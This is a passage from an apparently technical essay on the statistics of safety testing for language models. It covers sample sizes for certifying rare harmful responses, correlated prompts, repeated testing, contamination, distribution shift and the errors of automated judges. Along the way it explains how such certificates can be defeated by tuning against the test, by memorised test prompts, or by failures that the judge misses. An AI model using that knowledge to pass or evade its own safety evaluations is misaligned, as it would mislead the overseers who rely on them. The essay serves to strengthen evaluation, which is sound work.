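The formula for the worst-case risk contains a k*-th root, which turns an error of 1/√n into one of n^(−1/(2k*)). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^(2k*) times as many examples, which is 16 times for k = 2 and 1,024 times for k = 1.25. As k grows, the budget becomes a cap, k* approaches 1 and the factor falls to the usual four. With a small k, the adversary can put very large weights on rare examples, and the sample may contain hardly any of those.

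Duchi and Namkoong show in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) that no method can converge faster than n^(−1/k*) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower. For k = 2 the limit is n^(−1/2), so Zhou and Liu's rate of n^(−1/4) leaves a large gap. But Zhou and Liu's result applies more widely than Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound, which does not cover even classifiers that output yes inside an interval and no outside it.

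Yes-or-no failures allow a simpler certificate. If responses are deterministic, the worst-case risk rises with the average failure rate and depends on nothing else about the model. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) notes that minimising average error on a sample therefore also minimises worst-case risk on that sample. Testers of a frozen model can put the exact binomial bound on the average failure rate into the formula for worst-case risk. For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, finding no failures on 2,995 prompts gives a worst-case risk of at most 3.3%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3 million prompts.

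All these adversaries can select failures that have nothing in common, including the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 0.1% of a perfect model's responses as harmful, the model appears to fail 10% of the time on its worst 1% of prompts. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) addresses this by allowing only groups with a short description. The adversary starts from a prior over possible weightings and can move at most b units of information away from it, much as in a PAC-Bayes bound. For a fixed model, the error in estimating the worst-case risk is then of order √(b/n)/α.

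In the experiments, the adversary was a small network that took the main model's internal features and the correct label as input. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures, the celebrity photographs and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
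| Lowest CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Bitrate-constrained | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

Limiting the adversary closed much of the gap to group DRO without using any group labels in training. A simpler method that retrains on examples the first model got wrong did equally well on clean data but much worse when some training labels were wrong. The bitrate limit protects only groups that can be described in few bits.

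### Searching for a bad subgroup

With ten tags, a computer can check all 59,049 groups. With 50 tags there are about 7 × 10^23, too many to check one by one. The number of prompts that each group needs grows much more slowly. A Bonferroni correction for all 7 × 10^23 groups multiplies that number by only about 19.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that a classifier treats differently is as hard as predicting labels from the attributes when no rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find such a group quickly, even when groups are defined by combining yes-or-no attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a variant of the problem, and proves strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups.

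These are worst-case results, but common learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. Such a search can find an unfairly treated group, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

A group may also look bad by luck. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, and testers search 10,000 prompts with ten independent tags that each apply to half of them. There are 15,360 groups defined by the presence or absence of exactly seven tags, with about 78 prompts each. On average, about 44 of these groups will have two or more failures, and about one will have at least three, an apparent failure rate of at least 3.8%. Testers could even define a group as the prompts that failed, and its failure rate would be 100%. Kearns and colleagues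 call this overfitting.

One solution is to fix the collection of groups beforehand and use bounds that hold for all of them at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this with the bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times to estimate how much results vary by chance. The method can flag bad groups or certify good ones, even in infinite collections. However, a plain bootstrap is of little use for rare harms, because a group with no failures in the test data has none in any resample.

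Otherwise, testers have to write down the definition of the suspicious group and draw new prompts from it. The new results did not influence the choice of group, so they need correcting only for the number of groups the testers decide to retest, not for the thousands in the search. For the group with three failures in 78 prompts, 77 new prompts without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 3.8% or higher at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 new prompts without a failure, the same as for any named category.

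## What if test prompts are related or the test is used repeatedly?

The figure of 2,995 prompts applies when every prompt is drawn independently. Testers rarely write thousands of prompts that way. They fill in the blanks of a few hundred templates, ask a language model for paraphrases, translate each request into ten languages or take many questions from one document. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so each further version adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

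### The design effect

Suppose a test has n prompts in families of m, where a family is everything made from one template or source. The testers draw the families independently, and ρ is the correlation between the harm labels of two prompts from the same family. Each label has variance v = R_g(1 − R_g). The number of failures in a family then has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because there are m labels and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of them, each with covariance ρv. Adding up the n/m families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

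(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent prompts would give v/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 2,995 prompts have an effective sample size of 1,576. The effective sample size equals the number of prompts when ρ is 0 and the number of families when ρ is 1. Large families reduce it substantially even when the correlation is weak. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 with ρ = 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one.

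### Why rare failures need more than a variance

A certificate after a clean result depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and the variance alone does not determine that probability. Kaur therefore treats the design effect as a rough guide and prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate r, drawn from a beta distribution. The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the category's failure rate, and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). A family of m prompts produces no failures with probability

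b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

For a failure rate of 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.009 and b is 8.991. A family of ten prompts then has a 99.30% probability of being clean, compared with 99.00% for ten independent prompts. The test needs 429 families for the probability that all of them are clean to fall to 5%.

Other ways of spreading the failures over families give the same average and correlation but different sample sizes:

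| How failures are spread over families of ten | Clean prompts for a limit of 0.1% |
| --- | --- |
| Independently | 2,995 |
| One family in 10,000 always fails, and the others fail 0.09% of the time | 3,300 |
| Beta-binomial | 4,290 |
| About 1% of families fail 10% of the time, and the others never fail | 4,610 |
| Any way with ρ = 0.1, using the design effect | about 5,700 |
| Any way at all, counting each family once | 29,950 |

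The design effect is too pessimistic here. The row with 4,610 prompts is the worst case for this average and correlation, because a quadratic that equals (1 − r)^10 at r = 0 and is tangent to it near r = 10% is never below (1 − r)^10.

Finding ρ is harder, because if a test has no failures, all the labels are the same and contain no information about how failures cluster. Testers who have no outside evidence about ρ should count each family as one trial, in which case ten prompts from each of 2,995 families are no better than one from each. If they have good evidence that ρ is at most 0.1, ten prompts from each of 461 families are enough, which helps when variants are much easier to write than new templates.

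### How strong the correlation is in real tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results themselves. The formula adds to the usual variance the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

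| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. But the formula is no use when a test finds no failures, because every deviation is then zero, and so is the standard error.

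Clustered standard errors also do badly in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, grouped in clusters with different success rates, and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. The ordinary and clustered intervals both contained it too rarely. Only a Bayesian interval based on a beta-binomial model contained it as often as it should at every test size. That result is an average over models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it is weak evidence about models that fail one time in a thousand.

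The most direct evidence comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026), which kept the number of questions fixed and changed only how many sources they came from. One experiment used a small open model and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Each test had 100 problems.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of 95% intervals that assume independence |
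| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so increasing the problems per template from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation by about 25%.

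Qiu also tried estimating ρ from a separate pilot or from earlier systems' results, then widening the interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage for the 10 × 10 design to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85%, because ten templates contain little information about how much templates differ. However, ρ is specific to a model and benchmark. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Neither benchmark measures harm, so testers can't simply reuse these values for a safety test.

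### More prompts or more responses?

Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Suppose testers send ten prompts 1,000 times each and see no harmful response. Each prompt's failure rate is then below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but the testers have only ten draws from the category as a whole. If 26% of the category's prompts reliably caused harmful responses, the chance that ten random prompts would include none of them is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten thousand different prompts with one clean response each would have given a bound of 0.03% on the category's failure rate.

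Miller's variance formula shows the trade-off, using the earlier split into data variance and prediction variance. With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the observed rate is

(data variance)/n + (prediction variance)/(nk).

If the testers can collect only nk responses in total, the second term is fixed and the first is smallest when every response comes from a new prompt. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds in total. Repeats are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce. Some prompts do give mixed results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) found that the label changed across 20 sampling settings for 18–28% of 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model.

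The Claude 2 model card mixes prompts and responses as units, reporting 4 failures among 328 prompts with five responses to each. The rate per response was 0.24% (4 in 1,640) if each failing prompt produced one harmful response, and 1.2% (20 in 1,640) if all five were harmful. Kaur adds that the model card describes the model as disrupted in about half of the responses in one of the four cases, so the actual rate is between these two figures.

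Counting failed prompts instead of failed responses can even reverse a comparison. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming evaluation. Model B from the first section, which fails 2% of the time on every prompt, gives half as many harmful responses as a model that always fails on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. But if testers count every prompt with at least one failure in five responses, model B fails on 9.6% of prompts and the other model on 4%.

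A trial can also include more than one prompt. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different operator who starts over without any information from the first.

### What learning theory offers for dependent data

In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a version of the Rademacher bound for sequences whose dependence fades with time. The sequence must be stationary, so its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and β-mixing. A β-mixing sequence is one where the coefficient β(a), which measures how strongly events a steps apart depend on each other, falls to zero as a grows. The proof cuts n observations into 2μ blocks of length a and separates the odd blocks from the even ones. Blocks within each half are a steps apart,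 so treating them as independent introduces an error of about β(a) per block. The resulting bound is the usual one with μ in place of n and a slightly smaller δ.

Blocking makes the bound much looser. With 10,000 prompts and blocks of ten, μ is 500. Even for a frozen model with no failures, the bound is at least 6.1%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality for independent prompts. It also holds at 95% confidence only if β(10) is below about 0.00005.

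These mixing conditions suit weather records better than prompt sets. Prompts have no natural order in time, and two paraphrases are just as closely related if 5,000 other prompts separate them. Mixing coefficients are also usually hard to estimate, whereas it is often easy to tell whether two data points are related, as Zhang and Amini (2022) note in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*. They survey bounds based on a graph that links related points. One of these, Janson's inequality, divides the sample size in Hoeffding's inequality by the graph's fractional chromatic number, which is roughly the number of groups needed so that no two linked points share a group. For families of ten this number is ten, so 10,000 prompts count as 1,000 and the bound is 3.9%. Taking one prompt per family and using the exact binomial bound gives 0.3% if the test finds no failures.

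If the developer has also chosen the system on dependent data, the symmetrisation step in the Rademacher proof becomes harder. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) explains why. It allows the real sample and the imaginary second sample to have different joint distributions, so their two complexity terms no longer merge into one, and the imaginary sample's term can't be computed because nobody has that sample.

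Martingale bounds allow even more dependence. Suppose testers choose each prompt after reading all the earlier responses, and let p_i be the probability, given everything so far, that response i is harmful. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of the p_i ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This bound has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality and does not require independence. But it applies to the average risk on the prompts the testers chose. That average could be far below R_g if the testers drifted towards easy prompts.

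### Tuning against the test

When a model fails a test, its developer will change the model and try again. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts, and a test of 2,995 prompts finds 30 failures. If the developer fixes exactly those 30 and reruns the same test, it will find no failures, but the model will still fail on about 1% of new prompts.

How much repeated testing weakens the guarantee depends on what the developer learns from each attempt. Suppose an independent tester keeps the prompts secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops after the first pass or after 20 attempts. When making each new version, the developer then knows only that all the earlier ones failed the test. The developer could therefore have listed all 20 versions in advance, so the correction for a list of 20 applies, and 5,989 prompts per category are enough for the 0.1% limit.

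Suppose the tester also reports which of the 12 categories failed. There are 4,095 possible failing reports, and each could lead to a different next version. By the twentieth attempt there are about 4,095^19 possible versions, and a guarantee that covers them all requires about 161,000 prompts per category. This is a worst case, since few developers could make such full use of so little information. If the developer sees the actual failing prompts, as in the example above, counting versions gives no useful limit.

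If testers use fresh prompts for every attempt, the developer can read everything afterwards, but the testers still need to correct for retries. Without that correction, as in the earlier example, if 20 versions are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping that chance to 5% takes 5,989 new prompts per category for each attempt, or nearly 120,000 over 20 attempts, although testers can end a failing attempt at the first harmful response.

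*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for developers who search automatically for better prompts. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and evaluates them on separate test items. The method splits these items many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, reporting the winner's score from the search could overstate its performance enough to change whether the tuned version appeared to beat the default. The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation for large samples, so they suit average scores better than failure rates near zero.

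### Test prompts in the training data

A published benchmark can accidentally enter a model's training data. If the model has memorised harmless answers to a random half of the test prompts, only the other half can reveal failures. Finding no failures on 2,995 prompts then bounds the failure rate on new prompts at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If the model has memorised all of them, the test gives no bound. Testers usually cannot tell how many prompts the model has memorised.

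Rewording a prompt does not make it new. Qiu initially split the GSM-Symbolic templates into pilot and test sets within each difficulty level, and later found that most or all of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the test set at another level. Splitting by original question instead left the main result unchanged, but coverage on the 10 × 10 design fell from 80% to 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Leakage may explain only part of that fall. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain unpublished prompt collections under controlled access.

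### Stopping when the result looks clean

Testers can also mislead themselves by checking the results as they arrive. Suppose they try the four fixed plans from the earlier table in order, from the one that allows no failures to the one that allows three, and stop at the first one the model meets. A model exactly at the 0.1% limit then passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. If they keep adding prompts and check after each one, the model is certain to pass eventually, because random fluctuations in the failure count will push the bound below the limit.

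Bayesian methods do not avoid this. A tester with a uniform prior who stops at 95% posterior confidence would stop at almost exactly the same points as above, and would certify models at the limit just as often. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the principle that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, and so stays valid whatever made the testers stop. That principle is correct about belief, but it does not limit how often models at the limit are certified.

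The remedy is a bound that holds at every stopping time, and a betting game gives one. The testers start with one unit of imaginary money. They multiply it by 0.9999/0.999 after each harmless response and by 0.0001/0.001, or one-tenth, after each harmful one. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,

so the game is fair, and for any higher failure rate the testers lose money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a game ever multiplies the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers may therefore look as often as they like and issue the certificate once they have 20 units. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how soon methods of this type stop.

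| Failures so far | Prompts with a fixed plan | Prompts with the betting test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 5,885 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 8,443 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 11,001 |

For a given number of failures, the betting test needs 11–42% more prompts than the fixed plan, but it can stop early when there are few failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, the betting test needs about 4,470 prompts per category on average, or 54,000 for 12 categories, and eventually passes the model in all of them. The fixed plan with three failures allowed uses 93,000 prompts and passes the same model in all 12 categories 91% of the time.

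The choice of method matters more than what is lost by allowing flexible stopping. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Hoeffding-type bound for sequential tests. Under its formula, a limit of 0.1% would take about 3.4 million clean responses. *CITE* (2026) compares a test valid at any stopping time with a fixed-sample method on repeated answers from language models, and finds that the former certifies at most 8.7 percentage points fewer cases.

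The multipliers in the betting test are based on a guess that the model's failure rate is about 0.01%. A model with a true rate of 0.05% also meets the limit, but the test's money tends to shrink, and the model has only about a 50% chance of ever passing in a given category. Testers who expect such a model can choose gentler multipliers before they start, but the test then takes longer when the model has no failures.

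## What if the prompts or the judge misrepresent real use?

Suppose a model responds harmfully to every self-harm prompt that contains a spelling mistake, and to no others. Only one in 100,000 of the testers' prompts has a mistake, but 90% of the messages that distressed users send have one. The model then has a 97% chance of answering 2,995 test prompts without a harmful response. The resulting certificate, that at most 0.1% of responses are harmful, is correct for the testers' prompts, even though the model responds harmfully to 90% of distressed users' messages.

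Kaur gives the general construction. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of real ones, and suppose the model fails on exactly the prompts in some set A. The failure rate in testing, Q(A), can be arbitrarily close to zero while the failure rate in real use, P(A), is close to one. Finding no failures on prompts from Q, however many are tested, therefore does not bound the failure rate under P unless the testers also assume some link between the two distributions.

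### Adding the distance to real use

One possible link is a limit on how far apart the distributions are. Mohri and colleagues measure the distance from P to the nearest mixture of the test groups,

dist = min over q of Σ_x |P(x) − (q_1P_1(x) + … + q_KP_K(x))|,

where the sum runs over all possible prompts x. Their Corollary 4 extends the Rademacher bound for mixtures of groups to real traffic by adding this distance. For failure rates it has the form

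failure rate under P ≤ upper bound on worst-group risk + dist.

For a frozen model, the exact binomial bound can replace the Rademacher one.

Suppose 0.5% of real prompts belong to no tested group and the rest follow some mixture of the groups exactly. The distance from that mixture is 0.01, because the tested prompts have 0.005 less total probability than in the mixture and the untested ones have 0.005 more. The corollary therefore adds one percentage point to the bound, ten times the 0.1% limit. Adding half a point would be enough, though that is still five times the limit, because the failure rate rises by at most half a point even if the model fails on all the untested prompts and on none of the tested prompts they displace.

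With this sharper version, a distance of 0.001 uses up half of a 0.1% limit. The test then has to show that the worst group's risk is at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 prompts per category.

Testers cannot establish such a small distance by comparing samples. Long prompts rarely repeat, so two samples share almost no prompts even when they come from the same distribution. Testers can detect some differences by comparing the prompts' length, language or topic, but the distributions may still differ in other ways that affect the model's failures.

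### Reweighting the test prompts

Importance weighting makes use of what the testers know about how the distributions differ. It gives each test prompt the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), because

Σ_x P(x)ℓ(x) = Σ_x Q(x)w(x)ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of failures in the test is therefore an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

Suppose role-play makes up 10% of the test prompts in a category but 50% of the real ones. Each role-play prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the model fails on 6 role-play prompts and 9 others in a test of 3,000, the unweighted failure rate is 0.5% and the weighted rate is 1.17%. The calculation assumes that the role-play prompts in the test resemble real role-play prompts, and that the other test prompts resemble the other real ones.

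If the test finds no failures, the weighted estimate is zero and the largest weight determines the upper bound. Finding no failures in 2,995 prompts still allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% under Q. All of those failures could be in role-play, where each counts five times, so the bound under P is 0.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 15,000 test prompts, compared with 2,995 if the testers draw prompts in the real proportions.

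The method also requires overlap. If the test contains no role-play, no weight can make up for it. Even with full overlap, large weights make the estimate erratic. As a rough guide, n weighted prompts carry as much information as n/A unweighted ones, where A is the average of w² under Q. If one feature of the prompts is normally distributed and its real mean is s standard deviations from its mean in the test, A is e^(s²), or about 55 for s = 2. For ten independent features that each differ by one standard deviation, A is e^10, or about 22,000, so three million test prompts would carry about as much information as 136 unweighted ones.

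Cortes, Mansour and Mohri's *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* gives simple cases where the method fails. Its guarantees for unbounded weights require the average of w² to be finite, a condition related to the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The average is infinite even for a normally distributed feature if its variance in real use is at least twice its variance in the test.

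For text, testers must also estimate the weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts performance on new programming benchmarks by training one model to estimate how likely each prompt is in the old benchmark and another to estimate how likely it is in the new one. If such models make the largest weights half what they should be, the upper bound after a clean result will also be half what it should be, and the test results would not reveal the error.

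### How far benchmarks are from real prompts

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity by shared words and by sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings. The averages between benchmark prompts and user queries were 0.057 and 0.055.

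Part of this gap may reflect the variety of ordinary use, since questions about cooking and code also have little in common. But Kaur then measured the distance between whole distributions in two ways, and both confirmed the separation. By these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so agreement between the benchmarks would not show that either represents real use.

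None of these numbers can be used in Corollary 4, which needs a different kind of distance. They also concern ordinary traffic, and Kaur stresses that a benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary queries but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. No large public collection of real attacks exists to test this, and Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

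The comparison also does not show whether the prompts in a particular category are realistic. If self-harm is as rare in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in WildChat, the 9,089 queries contain only four or five self-harm prompts.

A company with its own traffic can avoid much of the problem by drawing its test prompts from that traffic. OpenAI researchers do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They run a new model on past conversations to predict how often it will misbehave after release. They looked at categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of challenging prompts did in all 4 cases they could compare.

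Random draws from real traffic satisfy the i.i.d. condition for the period they come from. At WildChat's rate of 0.05%, finding 2,995 self-harm prompts would mean screening about 6 million prompts, which is feasible for a large company. However, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. If other users sent 1% of the traffic, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1% even with a certified limit of 0.1% for the rest. Also, the later user messages in an old conversation are replies to the old model, and users might have written something else to the new one.

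Outside testers usually cannot see private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could take its place.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the labels have been taken as correct. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a harmful response, and f its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. The share of responses in category g that the judge flags is then

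J_g = sR_g + f(1 − R_g),

and solving for the true failure rate gives

R_g = (J_g − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

If the judge catches a share s of the failures in group g, the flagged share J_g is at least sR_g, so the failure rate R_g is at most J_g/s. If the judge misses 20% of failures, a certificate's upper bound of 0.1% on the flagged share becomes a bound of 0.125% on the failure rate. Testers can bring that bound back to 0.1% by using 3,744 prompts instead of 2,995.

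False positives are a bigger obstacle. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, a perfect model will get about 15 flags in 2,995 responses, and its chance of getting none is about one in 3 million. The testers could subtract the expected false positives with the formula above, but they would then have to distinguish a perfect model, with 0.5% of its responses flagged, from a model at the limit, with 0.58% flagged. They would need about 73,000 prompts per category to give a perfect model a 90% chance of passing.

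The subtraction also requires a very accurate value for f. If the testers believe f is 0.5% but it is really 0.4%, their test certifies only that the failure rate is below 0.23%, rather than below 0.1%. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 500,000 harmless responses labelled by humans.

Having people check every flagged response is far easier, since a perfect model would have only about 15 per category. If the reviewers are right, their checks remove the false positives and leave only the judge's misses, which are much harder to find because they are among thousands of responses that nobody has checked.

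### Knowing the judge's accuracy in each category

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still miss every failure. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99.9% of the time. To measure a judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches), testers need responses that people have confirmed to be harmful.

Evaluators also need to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each category. Suppose a judge catches 97% of failures in eleven categories and 40% in the twelfth. Its average sensitivity, weighting the categories equally, is 92%. Dividing a 0.1% bound by that average gives 0.11%, but the correct bound for the twelfth category is 0.1% divided by 40%, or 0.25%.

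*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four older safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests, and found that accuracy varied with the category of harm and the model that wrote the response. On direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. The responses were unusually difficult because people labelled only those that a different judge had already flagged, so these percentages are a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary test. The differences between categories and models are more relevant. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judges on about 350 prompts in six languages and found them less consistent in nuanced or regulated categories, though it had no human labels to show which judgements were correct.

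The exact binomial bound gives the number of confirmed failures needed. Testers can use half of δ for a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity and the other half for an upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures in the main test. The table covers the case where the judge catches 80% of the known failures and there are no confirmed failures in the main test.

| Known failures in the category | Caught by the judge | Lower bound on sensitivity | Test prompts for a limit of 0.1% |
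| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 56% | about 6,550 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% | about 5,210 |
| 500 | 400 | 76% | about 4,840 |

A hundred known failures per category, or 1,200 for 12 categories, is reasonable, since increasing it to 500 per category saves only about 370 test prompts. As before, a worst-group certificate needs no further correction for the number of categories.

Finding a hundred failures is difficult if the model rarely fails. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% produces about 100 harmful responses in 100,000, and people would have to read all 100,000, because collecting only the failures that the judge flags would make the judge's sensitivity look perfect. In practice, testers have to take failures from weaker models or write them by hand, and then assume that the judge would catch the tested model's failures equally often. The differences between models in *A Coin Flip for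 Safety* make that assumption doubtful.

### Combining human and automated labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large set of judge labels with a small set that both the judge and people have labelled. Its estimate is

judge's flagged share in the large set + average of (human label − judge label) in the small set.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size and gives its exact variance. With unlimited judge labels, the variance depends on how often the judge and the human labels disagree. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge from above, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, disagrees with the human labels on about 0.52% of responses, mostly because of false positives. The variance is then 0.0052/m for m human labels, about five times the 0.0010/m that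 testers would get by ignoring the judge.

A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its labels are less useful. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a good predictor reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in human labels that its predictions explain. For the same judge, R² is 66% if half of all responses are harmful, but only 11% if one in a thousand is. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers judges worth using if their R² is above about 40% and too poor to use if it is below 20%. If people check every flag, so that no false positives remain, this judge's R² rises from 11% to 80%.

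PPI can save labels, but its usual intervals rely on large-sample approximations, so they don't provide a certificate. If people label 500 responses from a model with a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that none of them is harmful. In that case, PPI++ finds no relation between the judge's labels and the human ones, gives the judge no weight, and returns an estimate of zero with a zero-width interval. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which items people should label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events.

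Recent small-sample methods were mostly designed for more common outcomes. Arawjo's software, evalstats, corrects for a judge's bias with as few as 15 human labels, but 15 harmless responses alone only put an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that lets testers check results as they arrive. In one experiment the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative, but 55% of the items were positive and the target was an interval ten percentage points wide.

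PPI also requires the small set to have the same mix of harmful and harmless responses as the large one. Testers who want to measure sensitivity will usually include many more failures. If half of the small set is harmful, the same judge flags 9.75 percentage points fewer responses than people do. PPI adds this difference to the share flagged in the large set, so a model that never fails would get an estimated failure rate of about 10%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this error because it uses separate estimates of s and f. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the mix changes, as long as s and f stay the same. But its intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide in their tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses.

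In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the same correction into a certification test. They estimate s and f from human labels and make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both. By their theorem, the chance of certifying a bad model is at most δ plus terms that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size. With 20 known failures, one of these terms is of order 1/√20, or 22%, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the theorem does not guarantee an error rate near 5%. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. They also derive a condition for when using the judge is better than using the human labels alone. By this condition, the judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% does worse than the human labels alone at a limit of 0.1%.

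The exact bounds in the table above avoid large-sample approximations, but they still require the judge to catch the tested model's failures at the same rate as the known ones. Without that assumption, people have to read a random sample of the responses that the judge did not flag. Showing that at most 0.1% of those responses are harmful takes 2,995 human labels per category, as many as a test with no judge would need. The judge's flags cannot reduce this number, because a model whose failures the judge always misses gets the same flags as one that never fails.

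## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the prompts?

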